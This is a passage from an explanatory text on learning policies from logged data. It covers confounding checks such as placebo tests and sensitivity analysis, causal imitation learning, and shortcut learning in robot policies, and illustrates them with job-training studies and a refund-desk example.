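Jackson and colleagues compared ten algorithms on nine datasets, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC and IQL, which both keep the agent close to the logged actions, did best overall. For at least some number of trials, ReBRAC came first on five datasets and IQL on four.

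Three methods that first learn a simulator from the log did much worse. Their developers had tested them only on simulated walking and running. On the datasets for other tasks, such as handling a pen or finding a way through a maze, all three ranked sixth or lower and failed to beat behaviour cloning with any number of trials. This was even though they take the rule for when an episode ends from the real task instead of learning it. Jackson and colleagues kept this feature to make their results comparable with earlier ones, but advise against it in future work. They also cite an earlier comparison by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, which varied the number of trials and also favoured behaviour cloning.

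The poor results on new tasks resemble those Smith and Todd got when they applied Dehejia and Wahba's models to other samples. Dehejia responded by choosing a new model for each sample, which Jackson and colleagues forbid. Both positions are reasonable because the two kinds of tuning use different information. An analyst can check balance without knowing the experiment's outcome, whereas developers who choose new settings for each task usually look at that task's scores to do it.

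Jackson and colleagues also combined parts of ReBRAC and IQL into a new method, TD3-AWR. Its curve was above ReBRAC's throughout on six of the nine datasets and above IQL's on seven. In some cases it was ahead even after few trials, although it had more settings to choose from. But they picked ReBRAC and IQL because of their results on these same nine datasets, so other tasks would be a fairer test.

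### When more trials lead to a worse choice

A few trials may not be enough to find the best policy. Suppose one policy keeps 67% of customers and another keeps 65%. The refund desk would need to try each on about 4,500 customers for that difference to equal two standard errors. Comparing eight policies this way would take about 36,000 customers, while the original log has 1,000.

With very few trials, testing more policies can make the choice worse. Jackson and colleagues found this with ReBRAC policies trained to make a simulated one-legged robot hop. Some policies had a lower average score than the most consistent ones but a higher best score. As the simulated developer tried more policies, once each, it became more likely to prefer one of these *distractor policies*, and the performance of the chosen policy fell.

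Suppose four steady policies always score 80, and four erratic ones score 100 half the time and 40 the other half, for an average of 70. A developer who tries all eight once and keeps the highest scorer will choose an erratic policy whenever at least one of the four scores 100, which happens 94% of the time. The chosen policy's expected score on later runs is 70.6, compared with 75 for a policy picked at random.

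## Checking for reasons the log does not record

At the refund desk, 40% of the angry customers who got no refund stayed. Unconfoundedness implies that 40% of the 400 angry customers who got a refund would also have stayed without it. Nobody observed what those 400 would have done without a refund, so the log is consistent with any figure from 0% to 100%, and no test on it can confirm the assumption. But an analyst who knows something about how the data were produced can run checks that could reveal evidence against it.

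### Placebo tests

A *placebo test* estimates the "effect" of an action on something it cannot have changed. Suppose angry customers averaged three complaints in the previous year and calm ones averaged one. Refunded customers, 80% of whom were angry, then average 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 earlier complaints, and the others, 20% of whom were angry, average 1.4. If the log doesn't record mood, refunds seem to have caused 1.2 earlier complaints per customer, which is impossible, so the log must be missing something. Adjusting for mood removes the false effect.

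LaLonde tested 1975 earnings in this way but had no earlier year to adjust for. Dehejia and Wahba's subset includes 1974 earnings, so Imbens and Xu could adjust for those as well as for age, schooling, race and marital status. They applied the same nine methods as before:

| Survey | "Effect" on 1975 earnings in the experiment | Nine estimates from survey men |
|---|---|---|
| CPS | $265 | −$1,587 to −$1,097 |
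| CPS, trimmed | $274 | −$1,689 to −$1,231 |
| PSID | $265 | −$4,347 to −$1,914 |
| PSID, trimmed | −$210 | −$4,229 to −$3,456 |

None of the experimental estimates differs significantly from zero, but all 36 survey estimates do. Imbens and Xu give two possible explanations. Unrecorded traits such as perseverance may have influenced both who joined and what they earned. Or the important confounders may be 1975 earnings and employment, in which case the main analysis could still be sound because it adjusts for them. People's earnings often dip before they join a programme, which fits the second explanation. The failed test therefore removes a reason to trust the main estimates, but it does not prove them wrong.

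The women's data also failed the test when Imbens and Xu used the number of children in 1975 as the outcome. They found no effect in the experiment, but five of the nine methods gave a significant effect with the PSID women as the comparison group.

Imbens and Xu's example of a dataset that passes the placebo test is a survey of people who played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s. It covers 43 people who won over $100,000 a year, 194 who won smaller annual prizes, and 259 who won a single prize of at most $5,000. Winning tickets are drawn at random, but some people buy more tickets than others, and winners were more likely to answer the survey. The data include earnings for six years before the win. Imbens and Xu adjusted for earnings in the first three years and used average earnings over the last three as the placebo outcome.

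| Comparison with one-time winners | "Effect" on earnings before the win | Effect on earnings after the win |
|---|---|---|
| Big prizes, unadjusted | −$330 | −$8,330 |
| Big prizes, nine adjusted estimates | −$870 to −$40 | −$10,270 to −$7,230 |
| Small prizes, unadjusted | −$4,580 | −$5,410 |
| Small prizes, nine adjusted estimates | −$2,040 to $360 | −$4,090 to −$2,400 |

The unadjusted comparison for small prizes fails the test, because most of the gap in earnings existed before anyone won. None of the adjusted placebo estimates differs significantly from zero. Some have standard errors above $2,000, so they could miss a large bias, but the doubly robust estimate is $180 with a standard error of $540. The lottery is also an easy case, because much of the assignment was random.

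Passing such a test does not prove that an estimate is right. LaLonde's misleading group of PSID women passed a test on 1975 earnings because the group's likely flaw arose a year later, in 1976. Bach, Klaassen and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation*, add that such tests often have too little data to detect a problem. Analysing only the datasets that pass can also introduce selection bias.

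### Using more than one comparison group

If the records contain everything that matters, the estimates should be similar whichever survey supplies the comparison group. Dehejia and Wahba showed how comparing surveys can expose a missing variable. When they included 1974 earnings, their estimates from the two surveys were similar. When they left those earnings out, the stratified estimates fell to between −$1,023 and $482 for the PSID groups but stayed between $1,234 and $1,588 for the CPS groups. That gap would have given an analyst reason to suspect that the records were incomplete, even without seeing the experimental result.

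A company can do the same with its own log. Suppose the refund desk refused some customers after listening to them, and others only because the payment system was broken that day. If angry customers in these two groups stay at different rates, the staff were probably acting on something besides the customers' mood.

The warning is not always clear. The PSID estimates without 1974 earnings have standard errors of about $1,400 to $1,500, so chance could explain much of the gap between the surveys. The gap also depends on the method, since matching with the full PSID group still gave $1,727 without 1974 earnings, close to the $1,402 from the full CPS group.

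The agreement between the surveys also disappeared when 1974 earnings were available. After Imbens and Xu trimmed the samples, their nine estimates averaged about $1,600 with the CPS and −$1,800 with the PSID. Trimming left different trainees in the two comparisons, which could explain part of the gap, but the experimental benchmarks for the two groups differ by only $1,600, less than half of it.

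Agreement between two groups can also mislead, because both may lack the same information. In the placebo test, the estimates from both surveys were wrong in the same direction.

### How strong would a hidden reason have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* accepts that some reasons may be missing and asks how much they could change the answer. The analyst sets a limit, Γ (gamma), on how far an unrecorded factor can shift the odds of an action. If x is what the log records, u is the unrecorded factor and b is the behaviour policy, *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) writes the limit as

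1/Γ ≤ [b(a | x, u) / (1 − b(a | x, u))] ÷ [b(a | x) / (1 − b(a | x))] ≤ Γ.

Γ = 1 means u makes no difference, which is unconfoundedness. Γ = 2 means knowing u could at most double or halve the odds. An older version by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum instead compares the odds of two people who look alike in the records.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a limit on the odds becomes a limit on the missing outcomes. Let q be the share of customers in a given mood who stayed without a refund. If the customers who would have stayed anyway had at most Γ times the usual odds of a refund, their share among the refunded customers is at most Γq. Applying the same limit to customers who would have left gives a second restriction. Together they place the share of refunded customers who would have stayed without a refund between

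max[q/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − q)] and min[Γq, 1 − (1 − q)/Γ].

With Γ = 2, this is 20% to 70% for angry customers (q = 40%) and 60% to 90% for calm ones (q = 80%). Four-fifths of the refunded customers were angry, so the overall range is 28% to 74%. In fact 58% of them stayed, so the effect of their refunds lies between 58 − 74 = −16 and 58 − 28 = +30 points. Other limits give these ranges:

| Γ | Possible chance of a refund for an angry customer | Effect on refunded customers, in points |
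|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | +10 |
| 1.2 | 77% to 83% | +3 to +16 |
| 1.5 | 73% to 86% | −7 to +23 |
| 2 | 67% to 89% | −16 to +30 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −42 to +58 |

The range first includes zero at a Γ of about 1.28. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* calls this value the *design sensitivity* of an analysis. It is low here, because a hidden factor that moved an angry customer's chance of a refund only between 76% and 84% could account for the whole effect if it was closely enough related to whether the customer would stay.

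The log cannot supply the right value of Γ, so the same paper suggests asking the people who made the decisions, such as doctors. The refund staff could probably say whether a customer's tone of voice ever swayed them that much. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate if the range is narrow, and otherwise collecting data that resolve the confounding.

Another way to judge how strong an unrecorded factor could plausibly be is to compare it with a recorded one. Imbens and Xu considered an unrecorded factor as closely related to joining and to later earnings as 1975 earnings are. For a trimmed sample of Dehejia and Wahba's men and the PSID, such a factor would change the estimate from $2,500 to −$271. With the CPS, even a factor three times as strong would lower the estimate only from $1,900 to $1,800.

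However, this check does not test the starting estimate itself. For LaLonde's full sample of men and the CPS, the estimate was $740, and a factor three times as strong as 1975 earnings would only reduce it to $557. But when Imbens and Xu used their other trimming rule, all nine methods gave negative estimates for the same sample and survey.

Bach and colleagues used a placebo test to set the limit on hidden confounding. They treated the experiment's control group as if it had received the training and compared its earnings growth with that of the CPS men. The true effect is zero, but the estimates for the three samples of men were −$692, $301 and −$326. They then allowed for hidden confounding of that strength when estimating the real effect. Once they also allowed for chance error, the ranges included all three benchmarks. This is only a partial success, because the limits came from the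 experiment's control group, which an analyst with only ordinary records would not have.

### What the job-training debate settled

Economists now broadly agree that an analyst estimating a treatment's effect from ordinary records should find out how people came to receive the treatment, check that comparable untreated people exist, run placebo tests, and report how much hidden confounding the result could withstand. When there are enough comparable untreated people, the choice of estimator matters less than it seemed to in 1986.

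Imbens and Xu answer LaLonde's original question with "sometimes", so the debate did not establish that records are enough. They consider modern estimates highly credible only when checks such as placebo tests support unconfoundedness.

The job-training data give only weak support for the first half of that rule. The two comparisons that came closest to their benchmarks, Dehejia and Wahba's men with the CPS and the rebuilt women's sample with the PSID, both failed their placebo tests, while LaLonde's misleading group of PSID women passed. The lottery data also passed, but no separate experiment shows whether the estimates are right.

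When a placebo test fails, an estimate may still match the benchmark by luck. This seems to have happened with the CPS average, where large errors for different types of trainee cancelled out. An analyst without the benchmark would have had no good reason to believe that average.

### Checks on sequences of actions

In a log of whole conversations, an analyst can run a placebo test at each step. For example, the analyst could test whether the staff's tenth reply "affects" the customer's tone in the eighth message, adjusting for the first seven. But the staff had read the eighth message and may well have responded to it, so a failure would have the same two explanations as the failure with 1975 earnings.

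A better placebo outcome is something the staff could not see, such as how much the customer spent last year. If the tenth reply still seems to affect that spending after the analyst adjusts for the whole conversation so far, the staff must have noticed something the log does not record. A conversation with 20 replies gives 20 tests, so a single failure may be a false alarm.

Sensitivity analysis also extends to sequences, but the ranges widen quickly. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) turns Γ into limits on the weights used in off-policy evaluation. If the log alone suggests that staff chose a reply with probability p, the true weight 1/p lies between

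1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/p − 1).

If Γ = 1.5, the weight for a reply that staff chose half the time could be between 1.67 and 2.5, instead of exactly 2. The weights multiply, so over 20 such replies the weight of the whole conversation could range from 1/38 of its usual value to 87 times that value.

The range is much narrower if a hidden factor affects only one decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes results for sepsis treatment and for a trial with autistic children. Conclusions about which policy was better still held with Γ above five when confounding affected one decision, but the ranges were already becoming less useful near 1.5 when it could affect every decision. Assuming that only one decision is affected might be reasonable for a hospital where a doctor's unrecorded impression matters only for the initial treatment, but not for a refund desk where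 staff hear the customer's voice throughout the call.

*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) proves that without some limit on how strongly unrecorded reasons influence the logged actions, no algorithm can give a useful lower bound on a policy's value in every case. It also shows that for any Γ above 1, two worlds can produce identical logs but give the same policy different values. No estimator can be right in both, and the unavoidable error grows with the number of steps.

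The survey also describes a study that built such limits into training. Using intensive-care records and limits between 1.4 and 2.5, the study produced a sepsis policy that relied less on fluids and more on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. This agrees with earlier reviews of clinical evidence, but the study did not test the policy on patients.

### Instruments and proxies

A log sometimes contains indirect information about what is missing. An *instrument* is something that changes which action people take but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose calls reach two clerks at random. One refunds 60% of customers and keeps 66% of them, while the other refunds 40% and keeps 64%. The first clerk gives 20 more refunds per 100 customers and keeps two more customers, so each refund raises retention by 2/20, or 10 percentage points. The analyst can calculate this without knowing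 anyone's mood, but the result is wrong if the more generous clerk is also friendlier and the friendliness itself persuades customers to stay.

A *proxy* is an imperfect sign of the hidden factor. Suppose the log doesn't record a customer's mood but does record whether they wrote in capital letters, which 80% of angry customers and 20% of calm ones did. Adjusting for capitals as if they were mood moves the estimate from −14 points to about −8, but the true effect is +10. Proxy methods try to remove the remaining bias by estimating how closely the proxy follows the hidden factor, often with the help of a second proxy.

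Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use proxies to recover the rewards a policy would earn, then use those rewards to learn a model for planning. Liao and colleagues combine instruments and proxies from several confounded datasets, none of which would suffice alone, and choose a policy pessimistically. They prove guarantees and support them with numerical experiments. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, report that their proxy method earned 65% more reward under confounding. They built the confounding into their test tasks, so they could be sure that suitable proxies existed. An analyst with a real log would have to argue from outside knowledge that such proxies exist.

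### Planning for the worst case

An agent can also learn from a confounded log without instruments, proxies or a chosen Γ, by assuming the worst about everything the log leaves open. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a lower bound on the value of each action:

q(s, a) = b(a | s) × [average reward after a + γ × average value of the next situation] + (1 − b(a | s)) × [lowest possible reward + γ × value of the worst next situation].

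Here γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The first part uses the cases where the demonstrator chose action a. In the remaining cases the demonstrator chose something else, perhaps for a hidden reason, so the method assumes a would have had the worst possible outcome.

The refund desk makes only one decision per customer, and the worst outcome is that the customer leaves. For angry customers, the bound is 0.8 × 50% = 40% with a refund and 0.2 × 40% = 8% without one. For calm customers, it is 18% with a refund and 64% without one. The agent therefore refunds every angry customer and no calm ones. This keeps 65% of customers, the same share as the staff kept, whereas always refunding would keep 70%.

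Without the mood column, the bounds are 29% for a refund and 36% for none, so the agent never gives refunds. The guarantee holds, since this policy keeps 60% of customers, but it is the wrong choice. The bound protects against overestimating a policy, and it favours whatever people did most often.

Li and colleagues tested the method on twelve Atari games. The demonstrator was a strong game-playing program that saw the whole screen. The learners saw the screen with some areas masked because the demonstrator paid attention to them. In Pong, for example, the mask hid the opponent. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so to a learner that could not see the opponent, centre shots looked better than they were.

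They compared their agent, Causal DQN, with three versions of a standard algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN). Two of these learned from the demonstrator's games, one with a memory of earlier screens and one without. The third learned by playing the masked games itself. Each agent trained for one million steps, and the scores are averages over five runs. The table gives scores for five of the games and the average for all twelve, scaled so that random play scores 0 and the demonstrator 1.

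| Game | Demonstrator | Random play | Best standard DQN | Causal DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.7 | −20.4 | 21.0 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 258 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Road Runner | 16,561 | 12 | 1,168 | 27,414 |
| Breakout | 219 | 2 | 5 | 131 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 68 | 282 | 980 |
| Scaled average, all twelve | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 1.04 |

Causal DQN beat the standard agents in all twelve games and the demonstrator in seven. In Gopher, the demonstrator chased the animal through its tunnels, which the mask hid. Causal DQN waited near the centre and moved when the animal surfaced, which worked better.

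The standard agents' low scores are not good evidence of the harm from confounding. The DQN that played the masked games itself, and so had unconfounded data, also averaged only 0.13. Li and colleagues note that a DQN usually starts to improve after three million steps, so one million was too few. The demonstrator also supplied new games throughout training, whereas a company's log is fixed.

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) extends the bound to continuous actions, such as how hard to push a joint. The method uses the confounded log to adjust the rewards of an agent that then practises in the environment, where it can still correct mistakes learned from the log. The paper also finds that the value estimates of Conservative Q-learning, which penalises rare actions, are not robust to hidden confounding.

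The Atari comparison did not include an agent that simply copied the demonstrator. Because the bound favours the demonstrator's most frequent actions, some of Causal DQN's success may come from imitating a very good player. Imitation would not easily explain the seven games in which Causal DQN did better than the demonstrator. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator relied on irrelevant details of the screen, which the masks removed.

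## Copying people who knew more than the agent does

An agent that sees each customer's mood can match the staff's 65% retention by copying them, without knowing what refunds do. If the log lacks the mood column, the agent learns only that staff refunded half of all customers, so it refunds half of the angry ones and half of the calm ones. How much this costs depends on whom refunds help:

| Whom refunds help | Staff keep | Copying agent keeps |
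|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally (10 points) | 65% | 65% |
| Only angry customers (40% to 60%) | 68% | 65% |
| Only calm customers (80% to 100%) | 62% | 65% |

The agent and the staff give the same number of refunds, so they do equally well if every refund is worth the same. If refunds help only angry customers, the staff gain three points by picking those customers out, which the agent can't do. If refunds help only calm customers, the staff give most of their refunds to the wrong people, and the agent does better by choosing at random.

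In general, let u be what the staff saw and the agent cannot, b(u) the chance that the staff act, and τ(u) the effect of acting. Then

staff's result − agent's result = average of [b(u) × τ(u)] − average of b(u) × average of τ(u).

This is the covariance between how often the staff act and how much acting helps. When refunds help only angry customers, the covariance is (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0)/2 − 0.5 × 10 = 3 points.

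### When copying is safe

Nobody can calculate this covariance without knowing the effects. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a condition for safe copying that requires only a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. A non-causal path connects the action to the outcome through something other than the action's effects, as in refund ← mood → staying. Copying is safe if the agent can see a set of features Z, all settled before the action, that blocks every non-causal path. Formally, the outcome Y and the action X must be independent given Z once the arrows leading out of X are removed. The agent then follows the demonstrator's P(action | Z) and gets the same results as the demonstrator.

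Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition is also necessary. If no such Z exists, no way of copying works in every world that fits the diagram. Without the mood column, the refund log fails the condition, although copying does no harm when refunds help everyone equally. The diagram shows that mood matters but not how much refunds help in each mood, so it can't rule out cases where copying can do harm.

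An agent can miss some of the reasons behind people's actions without harm. If staff give more generous refunds on Fridays, and Friday's customers are otherwise like any others, an agent that doesn't know the day will do just as well as one that does, because the day affects the outcome only through the refund.

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, drones film motorway traffic from above. They record each car's speed and position but not its tail lights, which the driver behind uses. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the driver always chooses correctly and scores 1. In the drone data, the driver seems to accelerate at random, half the time. An agent that reproduces this pattern perfectly is right half the time and scores 0.5.

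An agent may be able to copy the demonstrator even when nobody can estimate the effects of the agent's actions, for example because the log doesn't record outcomes. Copying can also fail when those effects can be estimated. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which anyone with the log can calculate how well any policy would do, but every policy open to the agent scores 0.5 and the demonstrator scores 1.

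### Several decisions in a row

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the condition to sequences of actions. In one example, an agent with cameras but no microphone copies a driver who reacts to car horns. If other drivers sound their horns because of where the surrounding cars are, an agent with a full view of those cars can work out when the driver would have reacted. Without the side cameras it can't, and its score falls from 1 to 0.5.

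When an agent takes more than one action, checking each one separately is not enough. In another of their examples, the demonstrator bases the first action on a coin hidden from the agent. Before the second action, a signal shows whether that coin matches another hidden coin, and the demonstrator acts on the signal. The demonstrator's two actions together always produce a good outcome. The agent can copy the second action exactly, but its first action no longer depends on the first coin, so the pair works only half the time.

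The analyst must therefore work backwards from the last action, assuming at each step that the agent, not the demonstrator, will take the later actions. Sometimes this shows that an early mistake won't matter. Suppose a clerk labels each complaint on a hunch, and later decides whether to give a refund using either the label or the customer's written request. An agent can't copy the hunch, but if it decides from the written request alone, its wrong labels won't affect the refund.

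### The brake light

An agent can also fail because it sees too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary agents that learn to drive from the same video. One can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the dashboard is covered for the other. The first agent learns to brake when the light is on, so it fails on the road, while the second learns to brake for pedestrians. The first agent's mistake, called *causal confusion*, is to rely on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but does not cause them.

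Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the mistake. Suppose a log has ten frames per second, and the driver brakes for two seconds out of every twenty. A model that always repeats the previous action is wrong only in the frames where braking starts or stops, so it predicts 99% of the driver's actions correctly. But when the model drives, it repeats its own previous action, so if it starts out without braking, it will never brake.

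In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action, rather than a brake light, to what the agent saw. The tasks were a hill-climbing car, a hopping robot and three Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. They trained identical networks with and without this addition, on the same computer-generated demonstrations.

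All the networks predicted unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. Agents that didn't see the previous action approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the agent that saw the previous action predicted the demonstrator better but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, in which one agent saw the car's recent path and the other did not:

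| | With past path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts vary a lot between runs, but the distances also favour the agent with less information.

Their remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs. They then found the right subset by trying out different ones or by asking the demonstrator, both of which require information that isn't in the log. On the two simpler tasks, a few dozen trials were enough to find the true causes of the demonstrator's actions.

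*Causal confusion* and missing information can have the same source. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden confounder that leads to both the braking and the brake light. An agent that could see the hazard clearly would have less reason to rely on the brake light.

### Repeating the last action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies the *copycat problem*, the most common form of causal confusion, in which an agent that sees recent history repeats the previous action.

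How strongly a policy's actions depend on its earlier ones varies with the type of model. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a small network could predict each action from the one before. Older robot policies, which output a single best action, were more predictable than the human demonstrators. Newer *diffusion policies*, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, had the opposite fault, with actions that depended on earlier ones 10 to 100 times less than the demonstrators' did.

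Driving policies still have a version of the problem, because a car's current speed and direction reveal a lot about what its driver will do next. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that models can get competitive driving scores from the car's own motion and route alone. *LEAD*, by Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), shows how much this depends on the test. On one test built from real driving records, a network without cameras scored 65.6, a camera-based model 86.4 and human drivers 94.5. On a harder version, which also checks recovery from small deviations, the network without cameras scored 12.7 and the camera-based model 31.4.

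*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) proposes a more direct test using Waymo's driving records. The test keeps a car's past second of motion but changes its destination, so that the car has to turn or change lanes where the human driver went straight. A planner that merely continues the past motion will fail.

### How small errors compound

Even an agent that relies on the right things makes some mistakes, and a mistake can put it in a situation the demonstrators never faced. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first error, then gets every later step wrong. It will get about 2 steps wrong on average over 20 steps, and about 37 over 100. An agent that recovered immediately from each error would average 0.2 and 1.

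Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the standard bound:

demonstrator's total reward − agent's total reward ≤ roughly R × H × ε,

where H is the number of steps, ε is the agent's error rate in the demonstrator's situations, and R is the largest possible total reward. If each step can earn up to one point, R equals H and the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps.

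Foster and colleagues show that the loss grows only in proportion to H if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the agent uses one rule throughout, and training penalises the agent according to the probability it assigned to the demonstrator's action. In their tests on a walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the loss as a share of the total reward. But the main result assumes that the agent's model can represent the demonstrator's policy, which it can't if the policy depends on something the agent can't see, such as mood.

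Continuous actions, such as steering, can make matters worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in control problems that look easy. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid this because they also cover situations slightly off the usual path. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that robot policies are often trained without such data. Because demonstrations rarely include recoveries, a slight motor error or delay can ruin a task.

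### Shortcuts in large robot datasets

Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn from far larger datasets than the agents of 2019 did, but they still rely on *shortcuts*, features that correlate with the right action in the training data but are irrelevant to the task.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. In a simulator, they instructed three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in parts recorded in different places, so a policy could tell the tasks apart by the look of the scene alone.

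In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied one thing at a time in a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. The table gives percentage success rates for two models, and for one of them after further training on more than 20,000 varied examples.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 | 97.6 | – |
| Camera | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
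| Robot arm's starting position | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Position of objects, or extra objects | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT's good score with reworded instructions is misleading, because on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, models still tended to go for the soup, and success fell almost to zero.

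This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the failures when the camera was moved. A policy that has only seen a table from one angle may misjudge distances from another, even if it never used the angle to guess its task.

Newer models still have this weakness. *w²VLA*, a model described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), succeeded 88.6% of the time when instructions were reworded but only 9.8% when the camera was moved. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which also tests delays and faulty readings, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 50% and another's from 94% to 58%. Blocking part of the view reduced success the most, to about a third of the normal rate on average.

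### What more data can fix

More data helps if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the action. Xing and colleagues express the strength of this link for a dataset made of two parts with nothing in common:

strength = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of viewpoints within each part, measured in bits. If each part has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the strength is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each part, C is 8 and the strength falls to a third.

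They tested the idea on a real robot arm by training π0 on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapping the viewpoints. π0 succeeded only 20% of the time and often did the wrong task. Adding a third task filmed from both viewpoints raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. Generating artificial images from the missing viewpoints raised success to 55%.

The wrong kind of variety in training data can make a model perform worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but used each viewpoint for only one task. One model's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the task. A larger log from the same refund desk would have a similar fault if staff always opened a refund form just before giving a refund. An agent could predict refunds from the form without ever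 learning when to open one, however many cases the log contained.

The extra training in *LIBERO-Plus* nearly solved the camera problem but raised success with a new starting position only from 22% to 30%, so the benefit can be specific to one kind of change. New camera views can be harder to handle on real robots. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot trained on several camera views placed headphones on a stand in only 5 of 30 attempts with new cameras. Training it to choose the same action from different views raised this to 14.

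The choice of model and training method also affects whether an agent learns the shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the swapped-viewpoint test in simulation with several models trained on the same data. One small model, SmolVLA, never took the shortcut until they replaced its vision-language component with another. Neither the size of that component nor its general ability predicted whether the model would take the shortcut. They also found that training the model in a way that made it harder to identify the task from the images alone often removed the shortcut without new data.

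None of this restores information that the log lacks, such as the customers' moods.

### What more sensors can fix

A new sensor can show the agent why the human acted, as side cameras do for the agent that cannot hear horns. *LEAD* tested extra sensors in a driving simulator, on routes of about two kilometres. The agent scored 43 with cameras alone, 52 with laser range-finding added, and 54 with radar added as well. The extra sensors may also have helped simply by measuring distances better.

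Nguyen and colleagues also narrowed the gap between the demonstrator's information and the agent's by making the demonstrator use less. Their demonstrator was a program with access to every car's exact speed and to objects hidden behind obstacles. They made it ignore pedestrians and cars outside the agent's view, and drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain. An agent trained on data from this modified demonstrator scored 34.1, compared with 22.5 for one trained on the same amount of data from the original, although the modified demonstrator drove no better than the original. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work with human drivers, who can't easily ignore what they see.

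Extra inputs do harm when they reveal the action but not the reason for it, as the brake light does. Removing such an input or limiting its influence can help. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a driving model in which one part plans from the scene without the car's own motion as an input, and reports that the model relies less on that motion as a shortcut.

### What longer histories can fix

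Earlier events sometimes contain the missing reason. A customer's first message may show anger that the latest one does not. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) gives the example of a robot that feels an object's uneven weight when lifting it and needs to remember this after putting it down.

But a longer history also contains more shortcuts for the agent to learn. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the training data's limited coverage of possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled people's demonstrations include few histories with mistakes.

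One experiment tested this on a simulated robot that had to enter a seven-digit code and remember how many buttons it had pressed. Training the robot to report that number as well improved its accuracy on new demonstrations. But when the robot acted for itself, its accuracy in tracking the number fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate from 56% to 19%.

Training the robot to predict 50 future actions at a time instead of 10 worked better and made it less dependent on shortcuts. Sobol Mark and colleagues also used a vision-language model to pick out a few key moments, such as each button press, and gave the robot those instead of the full history. Histories that differ only in unimportant details then look alike, so the demonstrations cover more of what the robot will meet. On real robots, this method had success rates 70% higher than the best alternative.

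Torne and colleagues had a different remedy for diffusion policies, which make too little use of the past. They trained the policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones, which roughly tripled the success of policies given long histories. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that this training helped only on some tasks.

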